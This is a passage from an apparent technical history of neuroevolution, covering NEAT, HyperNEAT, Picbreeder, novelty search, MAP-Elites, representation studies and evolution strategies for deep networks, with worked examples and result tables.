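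The history of one species is better evidence. At generation 100, its best network had no hidden units and followed the opponent even when the opponent had more energy. By generation 200, a change in weights alone had made the robot rest when it was well behind on energy, while its opponent wasted energy running around. By generation 267, the species had gained a hidden unit that could switch the robot into an all-out attack, and it had kept the resting behaviour. A second hidden unit, present by generation 315, improved the timing of the attacks.

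### Growing, fixed and shrinking networks

Stanley and Miikkulainen then compared growing networks with three fixed topologies, and with large networks that could only lose connections. They took the best strategy from each run and played it against the list of dominant strategies from each growing run. Each strategy's score was the highest level it could beat, as a percentage of the list's length, so a strategy that could beat up to the 13th of 15 scored 86.7%. The last column gives the average generation at which growing runs reached the same level.

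| Version | Runs | Average score | Equivalent generation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growing, from no hidden units | 13 | 91.4% | 343 |
| Fixed, 10 hidden units | 3 | 40.4% | 24 |
| Fixed, 5 hidden units | 7 | 80.3% | 159 |
| Fixed, topology of the best grown network | 5 | 82.4% | 193 |
| Shrinking, from 12 hidden units | 5 | 57.3% | 56 |

The growing runs did significantly better than all the others, including those that started with a fixed topology copied from the best grown network, which had 11 hidden units and 202 connections. The advantage of growth therefore cannot just be that it finds a good topology. Stanley and Miikkulainen's explanation is that each new connection joins a network whose existing weights already work well, whereas a search that starts with 202 connections has to set all the weights at once.

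The fixed versions were NEAT with its structural mutations turned off. A similar version had also done badly at pole balancing, where other methods succeeded with fixed topologies. The duel therefore shows that growth helps NEAT, but not that NEAT is better than every method of evolving a fixed network. The scoring may also have favoured the growing runs, since all the strategies on the lists came from them.

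The arms race also slowed. The last dominant strategy appeared at generation 354 on average, and almost 150 generations followed without another. Part of the slowdown comes from the test, because each new strategy has to beat a longer list. The number of dominant strategies is also a poor measure of quality, because the shrinking networks produced 23 per run, more than any other version, but many were only tiny improvements.

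### Evolution during a game

People can also supply the changing objective. *Real-Time Neuroevolution in the NERO Video Game* (Stanley, Bryant and Miikkulainen, 2005) introduced real-time NEAT (rtNEAT), which evolves networks while a game is running. Ordinary NEAT replaces the whole population after each generation, but rtNEAT replaces agents continuously, so the player sees the team improve gradually.

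In NERO, the player trains a team of virtual robots to fight teams trained by other players. The player sets exercises and chooses what the fitness function rewards, and can change those rewards while watching the robots learn. Evolution suits this use because each robot behaves consistently, with one network controlling it throughout its life. Standard reinforcement learning occasionally makes an agent take random actions to explore, which would look odd to a player. NEAT's species also help keep the robots from all behaving alike.

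### The limits of listing every connection

A NEAT genome needs a separate gene for every connection. The best network from the robot duel had only 202 connections. A network for images of 100 by 100 pixels has 10,000 inputs, and connecting each one to every unit in a second layer of the same size would take 100 million genes.

With a direct encoding like NEAT's, evolution also has to find repeated structures one copy at a time. If a robot has four similar legs, a pattern of connections that is useful for one leg would probably work for the others, but evolution has to build it four times. Natural genomes reuse information, which helps about 25,000 human genes describe a body of trillions of cells. Cellular Encoding had already evolved instructions for growing a network, but simulating growth adds steps between the genome and the finished network.

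Stanley proposed a way to skip simulating growth in *Compositional pattern producing networks* (2007). In an embryo, chemical gradients give cells information about their position, which helps determine what they become. A computer can give each part its coordinates directly. A compositional pattern-producing network (CPPN) is a small network that takes a position as input and returns a property of whatever is there. To draw a picture, the program feeds in each pixel's coordinates and uses the output as that pixel's colour or shade.

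Each unit in a CPPN can apply a different function, such as a sine wave or a Gaussian, the bell-shaped curve e^(−x²). The Gaussian gives the same value at x and −x, so it produces symmetry, while the sine wave produces repetition. Feeding the sine wave into the Gaussian gives e^(−sin²x), a row of identical symmetrical bumps. Adding 0.1x raises each bump slightly above the one before, so the pattern repeats with variation. NEAT can evolve CPPNs in much the same way as ordinary networks, except that each new unit also needs a function.

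Stanley tested the idea by letting people choose which evolved images would reproduce, an approach the website Picbreeder later used. The images contained patterns that researchers had often attributed to simulated growth, which suggests that an encoding can produce them without simulating how neighbouring cells interact.

### HyperNEAT

Stanley, D'Ambrosio and Gauci (2009), in *A Hypercube-Based Encoding for Evolving Large-Scale Neural Networks*, described how to use CPPNs to set the weights of a much larger network. In their method, HyperNEAT, the designer first gives every unit in the large network a position, usually on a flat grid. For each possible connection, the program feeds the positions of its two units into the CPPN, which returns the weight:

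w = f(x₁, y₁, x₂, y₂)

Here (x₁, y₁) is the position of the unit where the connection starts, and (x₂, y₂) is the position of the unit where it ends. Once all the weights are set, the program tests the large network on the task and assigns the network's score to the CPPN. NEAT then selects and varies the CPPNs.

In a small example, a network has a row of three input units and a row of three output units, both with units at positions −1, 0 and 1. The CPPN has one Gaussian unit, which receives x₁ through a connection with weight −1 and x₂ through a connection with weight 1. A third connection, also with weight 1, links the Gaussian unit to the output, so w = e^(−(x₂ − x₁)²).

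| Input position | Weight to output at −1 | Weight to output at 0 | Weight to output at 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 1.00 | 0.37 | 0.02 |
| 0 | 0.37 | 1.00 | 0.37 |
| 1 | 0.02 | 0.37 | 1.00 |

The weights are symmetric because the Gaussian's output doesn't depend on the sign of x₂ − x₁. The connection from −1 to 0 has the same weight as the one from 1 to 0, so evolution doesn't have to find that weight twice. Three weights in the CPPN determine nine in the larger network, and the same three could determine a million weights between two rows of 1,000 units.

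Mutations also change many weights together. If a mutation adds a connection with weight 0.5 from x₁ directly to the output, w increases by 0.5x₁. The weights in the top row become 0.50, −0.13 and −0.48, the middle row stays the same, and the bottom row becomes 0.52, 0.87 and 1.50. The left and right sides now differ, but both still include the original pattern.

With this encoding, Stanley and colleagues evolved networks of more than eight million connections that could perform a visual discrimination task. However, a person must again choose the number and positions of the units in the large network. NEAT grows the CPPN's topology, but HyperNEAT can change the large network's topology only by removing connections, which it does by setting their weights to zero.

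### Regular and irregular problems

HyperNEAT should do best when a good solution contains many repeated patterns. Clune, Stanley and colleagues tested this in *On the Performance of Indirect Encoding Across the Continuum of Regularity* (2011) by varying how regular a problem was. In one experiment, networks controlled a simulated robot with four legs and 12 joints, and their fitness depended on how far it travelled in six seconds. The HyperNEAT networks had 60 units and 800 connections, but some of the best came from CPPNs with as few as nine units and 26 connections. Clune and colleagues compared HyperNEAT with ordinary NEAT and with a version of NEAT that evolved the 800 weights directly.

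When all the joints worked properly, HyperNEAT's robots travelled significantly further than those from either direct encoding. The best robot from each of the 50 HyperNEAT runs had a coordinated gait. Most bounded with all four legs together, and others moved three legs together and the fourth in the opposite phase. Most robots from the direct encodings tripped or flailed. On average, only HyperNEAT's robots kept going beyond the six seconds used during evolution.

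The designer's placement of the legs in the grid influenced these gaits. When legs on the same side were adjacent, some robots evolved to move the legs on each side together. When the front legs were adjacent instead, some robots moved the two front legs together and the two back legs together. A designer can therefore use the layout to supply useful knowledge about the problem, but a poor layout can make a good pattern harder to find.

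Clune and colleagues made the robot less regular by giving some joints a constant error of up to 2.5 degrees in either direction. HyperNEAT kept its lead with one faulty joint. With eight, the version that evolved the 800 weights directly did significantly better than HyperNEAT, and ordinary NEAT did significantly better than HyperNEAT when all 12 were faulty. But the faults also lowered the direct encodings' scores, so they made the task harder in general as well as less regular.

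Clune and colleagues separated these effects in a simpler experiment, where the goal was to match the weights of a target network with nine inputs and nine outputs. They gave a chosen share of the target's weights the same value and set the rest at random. The size of this share made no difference to how well the direct encoding performed. HyperNEAT was ahead early on when at least 60% of the weights were equal, but after 1,000 generations it was ahead only when all of them were. By then the two methods were about even at 90%, and the direct encoding was better below that. HyperNEAT quickly found the shared value but could not produce the weights that differed from it. This test is particularly hard for HyperNEAT because those weights were in random places, which no simple function of position could describe.

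A problem can also look irregular and still contain a lot of repetition. In another task, each of 49 inputs had to control one particular output and no others. HyperNEAT beat the direct encoding even when the matching outputs were in random places, because the same pattern, one connection on and the rest off, had to repeat 49 times. On smaller grids, the pattern repeated fewer times and HyperNEAT's lead shrank, until eventually the direct encoding did better.

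Helms and Clune (2017) write in *Improving HybrID* that most practical problems are mostly regular with some exceptions. Clune and colleagues had introduced HybrID, in which HyperNEAT produces a regular pattern of weights and a direct encoding adjusts individual weights within it. HybrID matched HyperNEAT on regular problems and did better on problems with some irregularity. Clune and colleagues suggested that learning during an animal's lifetime may similarly refine a pattern set by its genes.

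## Novelty search and quality diversity, 2007 to 2015

Visitors to the website Picbreeder, which opened in 2007, bred pictures by choosing the ones they liked, whereas most of the searches described so far were guided by a score. Each picture came from a CPPN, a small network that turns a position into a colour or shade.

### Breeding pictures without a goal

A Picbreeder user saw 15 pictures at a time and picked one or more as parents. A version of NEAT then copied and mutated the parents' networks to make the next 15. The first pictures were simple patterns from networks with one hidden unit and five connections. Users could publish pictures they liked, and anyone else could continue breeding from them. People found thousands of interesting pictures this way, including butterflies, cars, apples and a skull.

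Woolley and Stanley (2011), in *On the Deleterious Effects of A Priori Objectives on Evolution and Representation*, traced the ancestry of the skull, which took 74 generations to evolve. Its ancestors looked like a crescent, a doughnut and a dish. People chose those pictures because they liked them, not because they were trying to breed a skull. Visitors who wanted a particular picture often found the site frustrating, while beginners without a plan frequently found something appealing within 10 to 30 generations.

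Woolley and Stanley then ran an automatic search with the same software, using six of the site's pictures as targets. The fitness function compared each candidate with the target by the shade of every pixel and the change in shade between neighbouring pixels. They ran the search 20 times for each picture, with a population of 150 and up to 30,000 generations per run.

| Target | Generations on Picbreeder | Connections on Picbreeder | Successful runs out of 20 | Average generations in successful runs | Average connections in successful runs |
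|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | 1 | 5 | 14 | 3,774 | 23.4 |
| Crescent | 12 | 7 | 11 | 3,500 | 26.4 |
| Eye | 12 | 16 | 1 | 4,840 | 24 |
| Warp | 5 | 12 | 0 | – | – |
| Butterfly | 90 | 75 | 0 | – | – |
| Skull | 74 | 57 | 0 | – | – |

People evolved the skull in 74 generations of 15 pictures, or 1,110 pictures in total, while each failed run of the search tested 4.5 million. The fitness function was also good enough to guide an easier search. When Woolley and Stanley supplied the right topology for the simplest picture, leaving evolution to set only five weights, 19 of 20 runs succeeded.

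They blame the failures on selecting pictures by their resemblance to the target. The pictures in the lineage that led to the eye looked nothing like an eye for roughly the first seven generations. A more accurate measure of resemblance would have made matters worse, because it would have penalised those early pictures more heavily. In the one run that reached the eye, the intermediate pictures resembled it, and evolution improved them by adding small pieces of network to fix one part at a time. This may be why the successful networks for the two simplest pictures had more than three times as many connections as the originals.

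The general argument is that selecting for a goal can eliminate the stepping stones that lead to it. A picture of a doughnut is a step towards a picture of a skull only because later mutations can turn one into the other, which nobody can predict. A search that scores pictures by their resemblance to a skull will discard the doughnut, but a person who likes the doughnut will keep it.

However, Woolley and Stanley chose the skull after someone had already found it, and they concede that a person trying to breed it from scratch would also almost certainly fail. The experiment shows that resemblance to the finished picture is a poor guide, and that a community with no shared goal can still find many good pictures. It doesn't show that searching without a goal is a good way to reach a chosen picture. Picbreeder also depended heavily on human judgement, since people can spot symmetry or the hint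 of a face at a glance. An automatic version would need something to replace that judgement.

### Rewarding what is new

*Exploiting Open-Endedness to Solve Problems Through the Search for Novelty* (Lehman and Stanley, 2008) proposed novelty search. The method replaces the fitness function with a reward for behaving differently from earlier candidates, and leaves the rest of the evolutionary algorithm almost unchanged.

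The designer first chooses a behaviour descriptor, the measurements by which two candidates count as alike or different. For a robot in a maze, this could be the position where it ends up. After testing a candidate, the program calculates its novelty, which is its average distance from the k most similar behaviours:

ρ(x) = (1/k) · Σ dist(x, μᵢ)

Here x is the candidate's behaviour and μᵢ is its i-th nearest neighbour. The neighbours come from the current population and from a permanent archive of earlier behaviours. The most novel candidates reproduce, and any whose novelty exceeds a threshold also enter the archive. The program checks whether a candidate has reached the goal only to determine when to stop.

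Suppose k is 2, the archive holds the end positions (1, 1), (2, 1), (7, 8) and (8, 8), and the goal is at (9, 9). Three new robots, X, Y and Z, finish their runs. As in Lehman and Stanley's maze experiments, the distance between two behaviours is the squared distance between their end positions.

| Robot | End position | Two nearest neighbours | Squared distances | Novelty | Ordinary distance to goal |
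|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | (1, 2) | (1, 1) and (2, 1) | 1 and 2 | 1.5 | 10.6 |
| Y | (9, 8) | (8, 8) and (7, 8) | 1 and 4 | 2.5 | 1.0 |
| Z | (1, 8) | (7, 8) and robot X | 36 and 36 | 36 | 8.1 |

A fitness function based on distance to the goal would favour Y, even if a wall stood between Y and the goal. Novelty search favours Z, which has reached a part of the maze where no robot had stopped before. With an archive threshold of 6, only Z would enter the archive. If later robots stop near Z, their novelty will be low and the search will favour robots that stop elsewhere.

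Lehman and Stanley give two reasons why novelty search need not wander forever. Many genomes produce the same behaviour, so thousands of different networks that steer a robot into the same corner count as roughly one behaviour. NEAT also starts with small networks, so the search tends to try simple behaviours before complicated ones.

The archive is meant to keep the search from repeatedly returning to the same behaviours. If the program compared candidates only with the current population, a region could seem new again once the population had left it. According to *BR-NS* (2021), earlier work without an archive suggests that keeping one makes novelty search more reliable and spreads it more evenly over the possible behaviours.

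### Mazes and a walking robot

Lehman and Stanley compared novelty search with fitness-driven NEAT in two simulated mazes. The robot had six sensors that measured the distance to walls and four that showed the direction of the goal. Fitness depended on how close to the goal the robot finished, and novelty on where it finished. A third version of NEAT chose parents at random. Each version ran 40 times per maze, with at most 250,000 evaluations per run.

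| Maze | Selection | Solved runs out of 40 | Average evaluations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medium | novelty | 40 | 18,274 |
| Medium | fitness | 40 | 56,334 |
| Medium | random | 21 | not reported |
| Hard | novelty | 39 | 35,109 |
| Hard | fitness | 3 | not reported |
| Hard | random | 4 | not reported |

The hard maze has dead ends that lead close to the goal, while the route to the goal starts by leading away from it. Fitness-driven NEAT kept evolving robots that ended up in these dead ends, and it did no better than random selection. NEAT's species did not prevent this because they protect networks with different structures, and such networks can still steer robots into the same dead end.

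Mazes suit novelty search well, so Lehman and Stanley also tried a harder problem, controlling a simulated two-legged robot with six controllable joint movements. The robot's network had only two inputs, showing whether each foot was touching the ground. Fitness was the squared distance the robot covered in 15 seconds. The behaviour descriptor was the position of its centre of mass at every second, so two robots that reached the same place by different movements counted as different.

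Over 50 runs, the best robots from novelty search walked 4.04 metres on average, and those from fitness-driven search walked 2.88 metres. The longest walks were 13.7 metres for novelty search and 6.8 metres for fitness-driven search. More than 40% of the fitness-driven runs settled on robots that took fewer than four steps, probably because throwing the body forward scores higher at first than stepping clumsily. Novelty search found repeating gaits in 80% of runs, but its distances varied more, with a standard deviation of 2.57 metres compared with 1.04 metres for fitness-driven search.

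The comparison is slightly uneven because the novelty measure used the robot's whole path, while the fitness function used only the path's end. Lehman and Stanley reply that building the path into the fitness function would have favoured a particular way of walking. In both experiments, novelty search also found smaller networks. In the walking experiment, its networks averaged 88 connections, compared with 273 for those evolved for fitness. Picbreeder's networks were likewise smaller than the re-evolved copies.

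Jean-Baptiste Mouret repeated the maze experiment in 2009 with an evolutionary algorithm that lacked NEAT's species and minimal starting networks. Selecting for novelty alone again found solutions fastest, so the result does not depend on NEAT. Adding fitness as a second objective produced more precise solutions.

### The case against objectives

Stanley and Lehman turned these results into a much broader argument in their 2015 book *Why Greatness Cannot Be Planned*, which questioned the common assumption that the best way to achieve something worthwhile is to make it an objective and pursue it with conviction.

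Lehman and Stanley argue that any ambitious achievement depends on a series of stepping stones, and that the early ones rarely resemble the result. Inventors often made the stepping stones to a major technology for some other purpose. A measure of closeness to the goal will therefore undervalue them. Their 2011 paper, *Novelty Search and the Problem with Objectives*, had already argued that the more ambitious the objective, the less its score helps guide a search. Lehman and Stanley conclude that people and algorithms seeking great discoveries should collect whatever is new or interesting and build on it, without deciding in advance where it should lead.

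One objection to novelty search is that it reintroduces the objective through the behaviour descriptor. *Discovering and Exploiting Sparse Rewards in a Learned Behavior Space* (2021) points out that the designer has to choose the descriptor by hand, using knowledge of the system and the task. *Agent Spaces* (2021) treats novelty search as a family of methods, one for each way of describing behaviour. In the maze, the goal and the descriptor are both positions, so a search that covers all the positions must eventually reach the goal.

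Lehman and Stanley had tested how much the choice of descriptor matters. When they recorded the robot's position 200 times during each evaluation, giving a descriptor of 400 numbers, novelty search solved the hard maze about as quickly as before. They also tried much coarser descriptors, dividing the maze into squares and treating all end positions within a square as identical. In the worst case, with only 16 squares, the search needed 117,107 evaluations on average, about three times as many as usual. But when they used fitness itself as the descriptor, only 11 of 40 runs succeeded. That descriptor treats all positions at the same distance from the goal as identical, so a robot that has found the right route may not count as novel if another has reached a dead end at the same distance. A coarse descriptor can therefore work, as long as it distinguishes useful stepping stones from dead ends.

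Novelty search can also fail when there are too many ways to be different. Lehman and Stanley removed two outer walls from the hard maze, so that robots could drive off into empty space and stop somewhere new every time without learning to steer around walls. Novelty search then succeeded in only five of 100 runs. They reply that fitness did no better, with two successes. That is a fair defence against the claim that an objective would have helped, but novelty search still lost nearly all of its advantage without the two walls.

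Lehman and Stanley expect similar trouble with classification. There are 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰, ways to sort 100 pictures into two groups. Nearly all of them are useless, and no physical constraint, such as a wall or gravity, rules them out. Lehman and Stanley suggest counting only candidates that meet some minimum requirement. This could make the search manageable, but the requirement is another judgement about what is worth having, so it gives up part of the original idea.

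Many searches with objectives also work. NEAT learned to balance two poles using a score, HyperNEAT's four-legged robots learned to run when scored on distance, and fitness-driven NEAT solved the medium maze every time. Language models are harder to reconcile with the book's argument, because gradient descent on a fixed objective, predicting text, has given them a wide range of abilities. A defender could answer that this training never scored most of those abilities directly, so they are closer to Picbreeder's skull than to a planned result. But the training still followed a single objective without reaching a dead end.

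Lehman and Stanley's claims about novelty search are more modest than the book's title. They say it would be wrong to conclude that novelty search is better than searching with an objective, and they recommend using an objective to tune a rough solution found by novelty search.

The historical part of the argument is weaker than the experiments because it relies on hindsight. Tracing a great invention back through its unexpected ancestors leaves out the undirected work that led nowhere and the planned work that succeeded. The maze results include the failures, and they support a narrower claim, that novelty is a better guide than fitness when the score is deceptive and the possible behaviours are limited. Since nobody can be sure beforehand that a score is deceptive, it makes sense to use both novelty and fitness.

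### Keeping the best of each kind

Novelty search gives almost no reward for improving a behaviour it has already found. If one robot has reached a spot by stumbling, a second robot that gets there efficiently receives a novelty score near zero. Quality diversity methods address this by searching for many kinds of candidate and the best of each kind.

Novelty search with local competition, an early quality diversity algorithm, scores each candidate on its novelty and on how many of its nearest neighbours in behaviour space it outperforms. If the descriptor is body weight and the aim is speed, a heavy robot that is faster than 12 of its 15 nearest neighbours gets a local score of 12, even if every light robot is faster. The search favours candidates that no other candidate beats on both scores, so heavy robots can keep improving without competing with light ones.

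Mouret and Jeff Clune introduced a simpler method, MAP-Elites, in *Illuminating search spaces by mapping elites* (2015). The designer chooses a few features of behaviour or body shape and divides their possible values into a grid. Each cell of the grid stores only the best candidate found so far with those features, called its elite. The program fills some cells with random candidates and then repeats a short cycle:

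1. Pick an occupied cell at random, then copy and mutate its elite.
2. Test the new candidate to measure its score and its features.
3. Find the cell that matches those features.
4. Store the candidate if the cell is empty or if it beats the elite already there. Otherwise discard it.

In a small example, the candidates are walking robots and the score is speed in centimetres per second. The features are height (low, medium or tall) and step length (short, medium or long), which gives nine cells. The random candidates fill three cells: a low robot with short steps scores 5, a medium-height robot with medium steps scores 9, and a tall robot with long steps scores 3.

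| Cycle | Parent | Child's cell | Child's speed | Speed already in cell | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | low, short (5) | low, medium | 4 | empty | stored |
| 2 | low, medium (4) | low, long | 8 | empty | stored |
| 3 | medium, medium (9) | tall, long | 7 | 3 | replaces elite |
| 4 | tall, long (7) | medium, medium | 6 | 9 | discarded |
| 5 | low, long (8) | medium, medium | 12 | 9 | replaces elite |

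After five cycles, the grid looks like this:

| Height | Short steps | Medium steps | Long steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tall | empty | empty | 7 |
| Medium | empty | 12 | empty |
| Low | 5 | 4 | 8 |

The child in cycle 1 was slower than its parent, so a search that accepted only improvements would have rejected it. MAP-Elites kept it because its cell was empty, and two mutations later its descendant was the fastest robot on the grid. The method keeps such stepping stones while still selecting by score, but the designer has to choose the features.

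The method also needs many evaluations. With ten divisions per feature, two features give 100 cells, but six give a million. In *Discovering the Elite Hypervolume by Leveraging Interspecies Correlation*, Vassiliades and Mouret (2018) name the number of evaluations as the method's main drawback. They suggest reducing it by using what elites have in common, since candidates that behave very differently can still have similar genomes if they are all good at the task. Picking parents at random also wastes evaluations. *Geodesics, Non-linearities and the Archive of Novelty Search* (2022) reports that picking parents at random from a novelty archive made the search extremely slow, because progress depended on picking one of the few useful parents.

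In *Robots that can adapt like animals* (2014, published in *Nature* in 2015), Antoine Cully and colleagues used MAP-Elites to help a damaged six-legged robot find a new way of walking without first working out what had broken. Before the robot was damaged, they ran the algorithm on a simulation of it. The features were how much of the time each leg touched the ground, and the map held about 13,000 different gaits with a predicted speed for each.

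When the real robot's performance drops, the robot tries the most promising gait from the map and measures the speed. It then corrects its predictions for that gait and similar ones. For example, if a gait that relies on the front left leg fails, the predictions for other gaits that rely on that leg also fall, so the robot next tries a quite different gait. It stops searching when the speed of a gait it has tested exceeds 90% of the highest speed still predicted for any gait.

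The robot found working gaits after five kinds of damage, including broken and missing legs, and could adapt in less than two minutes. A robotic arm also adapted to 14 kinds of joint damage. The fastest gait for an undamaged robot would probably have been useless in many of these cases, whereas a large map is likely to include gaits that hardly use the broken leg. This is good evidence for keeping a variety of solutions, but not for abandoning objectives, because every gait in the map was selected for its speed.

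### Inside Picbreeder's networks

Picbreeder drew new attention ten years later because of the internal structure of its networks. In *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*, Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025) compared the network that produced Picbreeder's skull image with one trained by gradient descent to draw the same skull. They first rearranged the Picbreeder network into regular layers without changing what it computed. They then gave a second network the same layers but random weights, and trained it until its picture looked identical.

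Kumar and colleagues drew each hidden unit's activity across the skull image as a separate picture. In the Picbreeder network, left-right symmetry appears in the early layers, and later units build on it. Some units correspond to the skull's overall shape and others to its eyes, nose or mouth. In the trained network, the hidden units look like a disorderly patchwork, and the two halves of the skull match only in the final output.

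Changing one weight at a time gave a similar contrast. In the Picbreeder network, changing one weight opens and closes the mouth, and changing another makes an eye wink. In the trained network, changing a weight distorts the skull in ways with no obvious meaning. Kumar and colleagues selected examples that showed each network at its best, but also published the full set.

They call the trained network's organisation a fractured entangled representation. It is fractured because it stores one regularity, such as symmetry, in several separate pieces, and entangled because features that should vary independently affect one another. The Picbreeder network comes close to the opposite, a unified factored representation. They suggest that fractured representations could make it harder for a network to generalise, produce new ideas or keep learning.

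The study does not establish what caused the difference. The Picbreeder network grew from a small one under human selection, and its picture became symmetrical long before it looked like a skull. The other network started at full size and was trained directly on the finished picture. Woolley and Stanley's re-evolved networks were also bloated, although they were produced by NEAT rather than gradient descent, which suggests that the fixed goal is the more likely cause. Human selection may matter just as much. Picbreeder's users saw mutated versions of a picture in every generation, so a lineage whose mutations looked good was more likely to continue. Ordinary training does not reward a network for producing good pictures after random changes to its weights.

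Kumar and colleagues also say they are not claiming that Picbreeder's search is better than conventional training. They examined only three pictures in detail, and their evidence about language models is indirect. GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI released in 2020, correctly added up pencils, pens and erasers in three out of three attempts, but got chickens, ducks and geese wrong every time. This would be expected if the model had separate, overlapping ways of adding, but there could be other explanations. GPT-4 did not make this mistake, but it is unclear whether its representation was better or it had simply seen more examples.

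In *Unified Factored Representations Resist Catastrophic Forgetting*, Lehman and Stanley (2026) tested whether the difference has practical effects. They repeatedly retrained networks on one part of a picture and measured how much the rest deteriorated. In one task, they trained the networks to open and close the skull's mouth, then checked the part of the face outside the training area. After 30 rounds, the Picbreeder networks had preserved the rest of the picture better than the gradient-trained ones in all four tasks where the change suited their structure. When the change was an arbitrary X painted on one side of the skull, the rest of the picture deteriorated a great deal in both kinds of network.

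Networks can also get this benefit without evolution. Lehman and Stanley penalised asymmetry inside a gradient-trained butterfly network, and it forgot 47% less. They had to know beforehand that butterflies are symmetrical. Sheppard, Albalak and colleagues (2026) avoid the need for such knowledge in *Are UFOs Real?* by training a second network to compress the first one's internal activity, and penalising the first network when its activity is hard to compress. The butterfly network they trained this way had visibly more regular hidden units.

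They also tried the penalty on division modulo 97, arithmetic in which numbers wrap around at 97. Networks often memorise the training examples for this task long before they can solve new ones. With the penalty, the network learned to solve new examples in about one-twelfth as many training steps. These results suggest that gradient descent can produce some of the regularity found by Picbreeder's open-ended search if the training rewards it. Kumar and colleagues had suggested that well-organised representations might require such a search.

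## Neuroevolution with deep networks, 2017 to 2026

HyperNEAT could produce a network with eight million connections, but evolution worked only on the small CPPN that generated them. Researchers used gradient descent to set millions of weights individually, and many assumed that evolution could never do it. In a space with millions of dimensions, a random mutation is almost certain to be nearly perpendicular to the direction that raises the score fastest, so most of the change doesn't help and some of it may do harm.

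### From random noise to a gradient

Evolution strategies (ES) reduce this waste by averaging many mutations, each weighted by its score. Suppose a network has two weights, x and y, both equal to 1, and its score is −(x − 3)² − (y − 2)². Each mutation adds random noise of size σ = 0.1 to the weights. Like Salimans and colleagues, we test each mutation along with its opposite.

| Noise ε | Weights tested | Score F | F × ε |
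|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 1.1, 1.1 | −4.42 | (−4.42, −4.42) |
| (−1, −1) | 0.9, 0.9 | −5.62 | (5.62, 5.62) |
| (1, −1) | 1.1, 0.9 | −4.82 | (−4.82, 4.82) |
| (−1, 1) | 0.9, 1.1 | −5.22 | (5.22, −5.22) |

The last column adds up to (1.6, 0.8). Dividing this by nσ = 4 × 0.1 gives (4, 2), which is exactly the gradient at that point. A step of 0.1 times this estimate moves the weights to 1.4 and 1.2 and raises the score from −5 to −3.2.

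The estimate is exact because the four mutations cover both dimensions evenly. The first pair alone would give (6, 6), which still points uphill but moves y too far. A large network has far more weights than the search can test copies, so the search's estimates always contain errors like this. In *The Evolution Strategies Paradox*, Dailey, Schweighofer and colleagues (2026) calculated the size of these errors for a simple sloping landscape. With d weights and n copies, the sideways part of each step is about √((d − 1)/n) times as large as the uphill part. The ratio is about 63 for four million weights and 1,000 copies, and about 15,000 for a language model with seven billion weights and 30 copies.

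Sideways movement matters only if it affects the score, and in a large network much of it may have no effect. Salimans and colleagues even got slightly better results on Atari games with the larger of two networks.

### The 2017 results

Salimans and colleagues at OpenAI also found a way to spread the work over many computers with little communication. Each machine has the others' random seeds, so it can regenerate their noise and needs to receive only a score from each, whereas distributed gradient descent has to send whole gradients. A simulated humanoid took 11 hours to learn to walk on one 18-core machine and 10 minutes on 1,440 cores.

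They then trained networks to play 51 Atari games from the screen image. Each game took a billion frames and about an hour on 720 processors. ES beat the published results of A3C, a leading reinforcement-learning method of the time, after one day of training on 23 games and lost on 28. It used about three times as many frames but similar computation, because it needed no backpropagation. The scores varied widely, as these four games show. DQN is an earlier reinforcement-learning method.

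| Game | DQN | A3C | ES |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kangaroo | 2,696 | 106 | 11,200 |
| Venture | 54 | 19 | 760 |
| Breakout | 304 | 552 | 9.5 |
| Q*bert | 4,590 | 13,752 | 147.5 |

ES approximates a gradient, so its success left open whether evolution could work without one. *Deep Neuroevolution* (Such, Madhavan and colleagues, 2017), a paper from Uber, tested this with a very simple genetic algorithm that used no crossover. Each generation had about 1,000 networks with more than four million weights each. The program copied the highest-scoring networks, added random noise to every weight and kept the best network unchanged. To save memory, it stored each network as the list of random seeds that produced its mutations, which took only thousands of bytes.

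On 13 Atari games, the genetic algorithm, ES and DQN each had the best score on three, and A3C on four. The genetic algorithm trained in about four hours on one desktop computer with four graphics processors, while DQN took 7 to 10 days. These comparisons are rough, because the genetic algorithm used a billion frames per game and DQN only 200 million, and Such and colleagues did only five runs per game.

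Random search did worse than the genetic algorithm on every game but beat DQN on three, ES on three and A3C on six. In Skiing and Venture, the genetic algorithm overtook DQN's final score in its first generation, before any selection. A high score on such a game is therefore weak evidence that a learning method works, unless random search does clearly worse. Selection mattered a great deal, however, in a deceptive maze that the networks saw as images, where novelty search succeeded and ES, DQN, A3C and the score-driven genetic algorithm all failed.

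### Designing networks for gradient descent

Another line of work used evolution to design the network and gradient descent to train its weights. Miikkulainen and colleagues introduced CoDeepNEAT in *Evolving Deep Neural Networks* (2017). It extends NEAT from single units to whole layers and evolves two populations, one of modules, which are small groups of connected layers, and one of blueprints, which are plans for combining modules. Each position in a blueprint names a species of module.

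To test a blueprint, the program fills each position with a module from the species named there, using the same module wherever that species appears. It trains the assembled network briefly by gradient descent and measures its accuracy on images it has not seen. The fitness of each blueprint and module is the average accuracy of the networks it was part of, so a module used in networks with accuracies of 70%, 74% and 78% gets a fitness of 74%. Reusing modules gives the network a repeated structure, as in many successful networks designed by people. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images in ten classes, the best network had an error of 7.3% after full training.

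Real and colleagues at Google used much more computation in *Large-Scale Evolution of Image Classifiers* (2017). Their search began with trivial networks and kept a population of 1,000. Each of 250 machines repeatedly picked two networks, deleted the less accurate one and trained a mutated copy of the other. The best network reached 94.6% accuracy on CIFAR-10. *Regularized Evolution for Image Classifier Architecture Search* (2018) varied only the small blocks of layers that a larger network repeats. It also deleted the oldest network instead of the worst, so a design that scored well through a lucky training run soon disappeared unless its retrained descendants also scored well. A scaled-up version of AmoebaNet-A, one of the designs it found, set a record of 83.9% accuracy on ImageNet, a much larger image benchmark. On the same hardware, evolution found good designs sooner than reinforcement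 learning.

The architecture searches also had trouble beating random search. Li and Talwalkar found in *Random Search and Reproducibility for Neural Architecture Search* (2019) that random search with early stopping did at least as well as ENAS, a leading search method, on two standard tests. One likely reason is that people had already restricted the choices to mostly good designs, in which case the final accuracy reflects their knowledge as well as the search.

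### Fine-tuning language models

ES returned to large networks in 2025, when Qiu and colleagues used it to fine-tune every weight of language models with up to eight billion weights. Fine-tuning adapts a model that has already learned from a large body of text. Their main test was Countdown, a puzzle in which the model must combine given numbers to reach a target. For example, given 100, 50, 6 and 3, it can reach 950 with 100 × (6 + 3) + 50.

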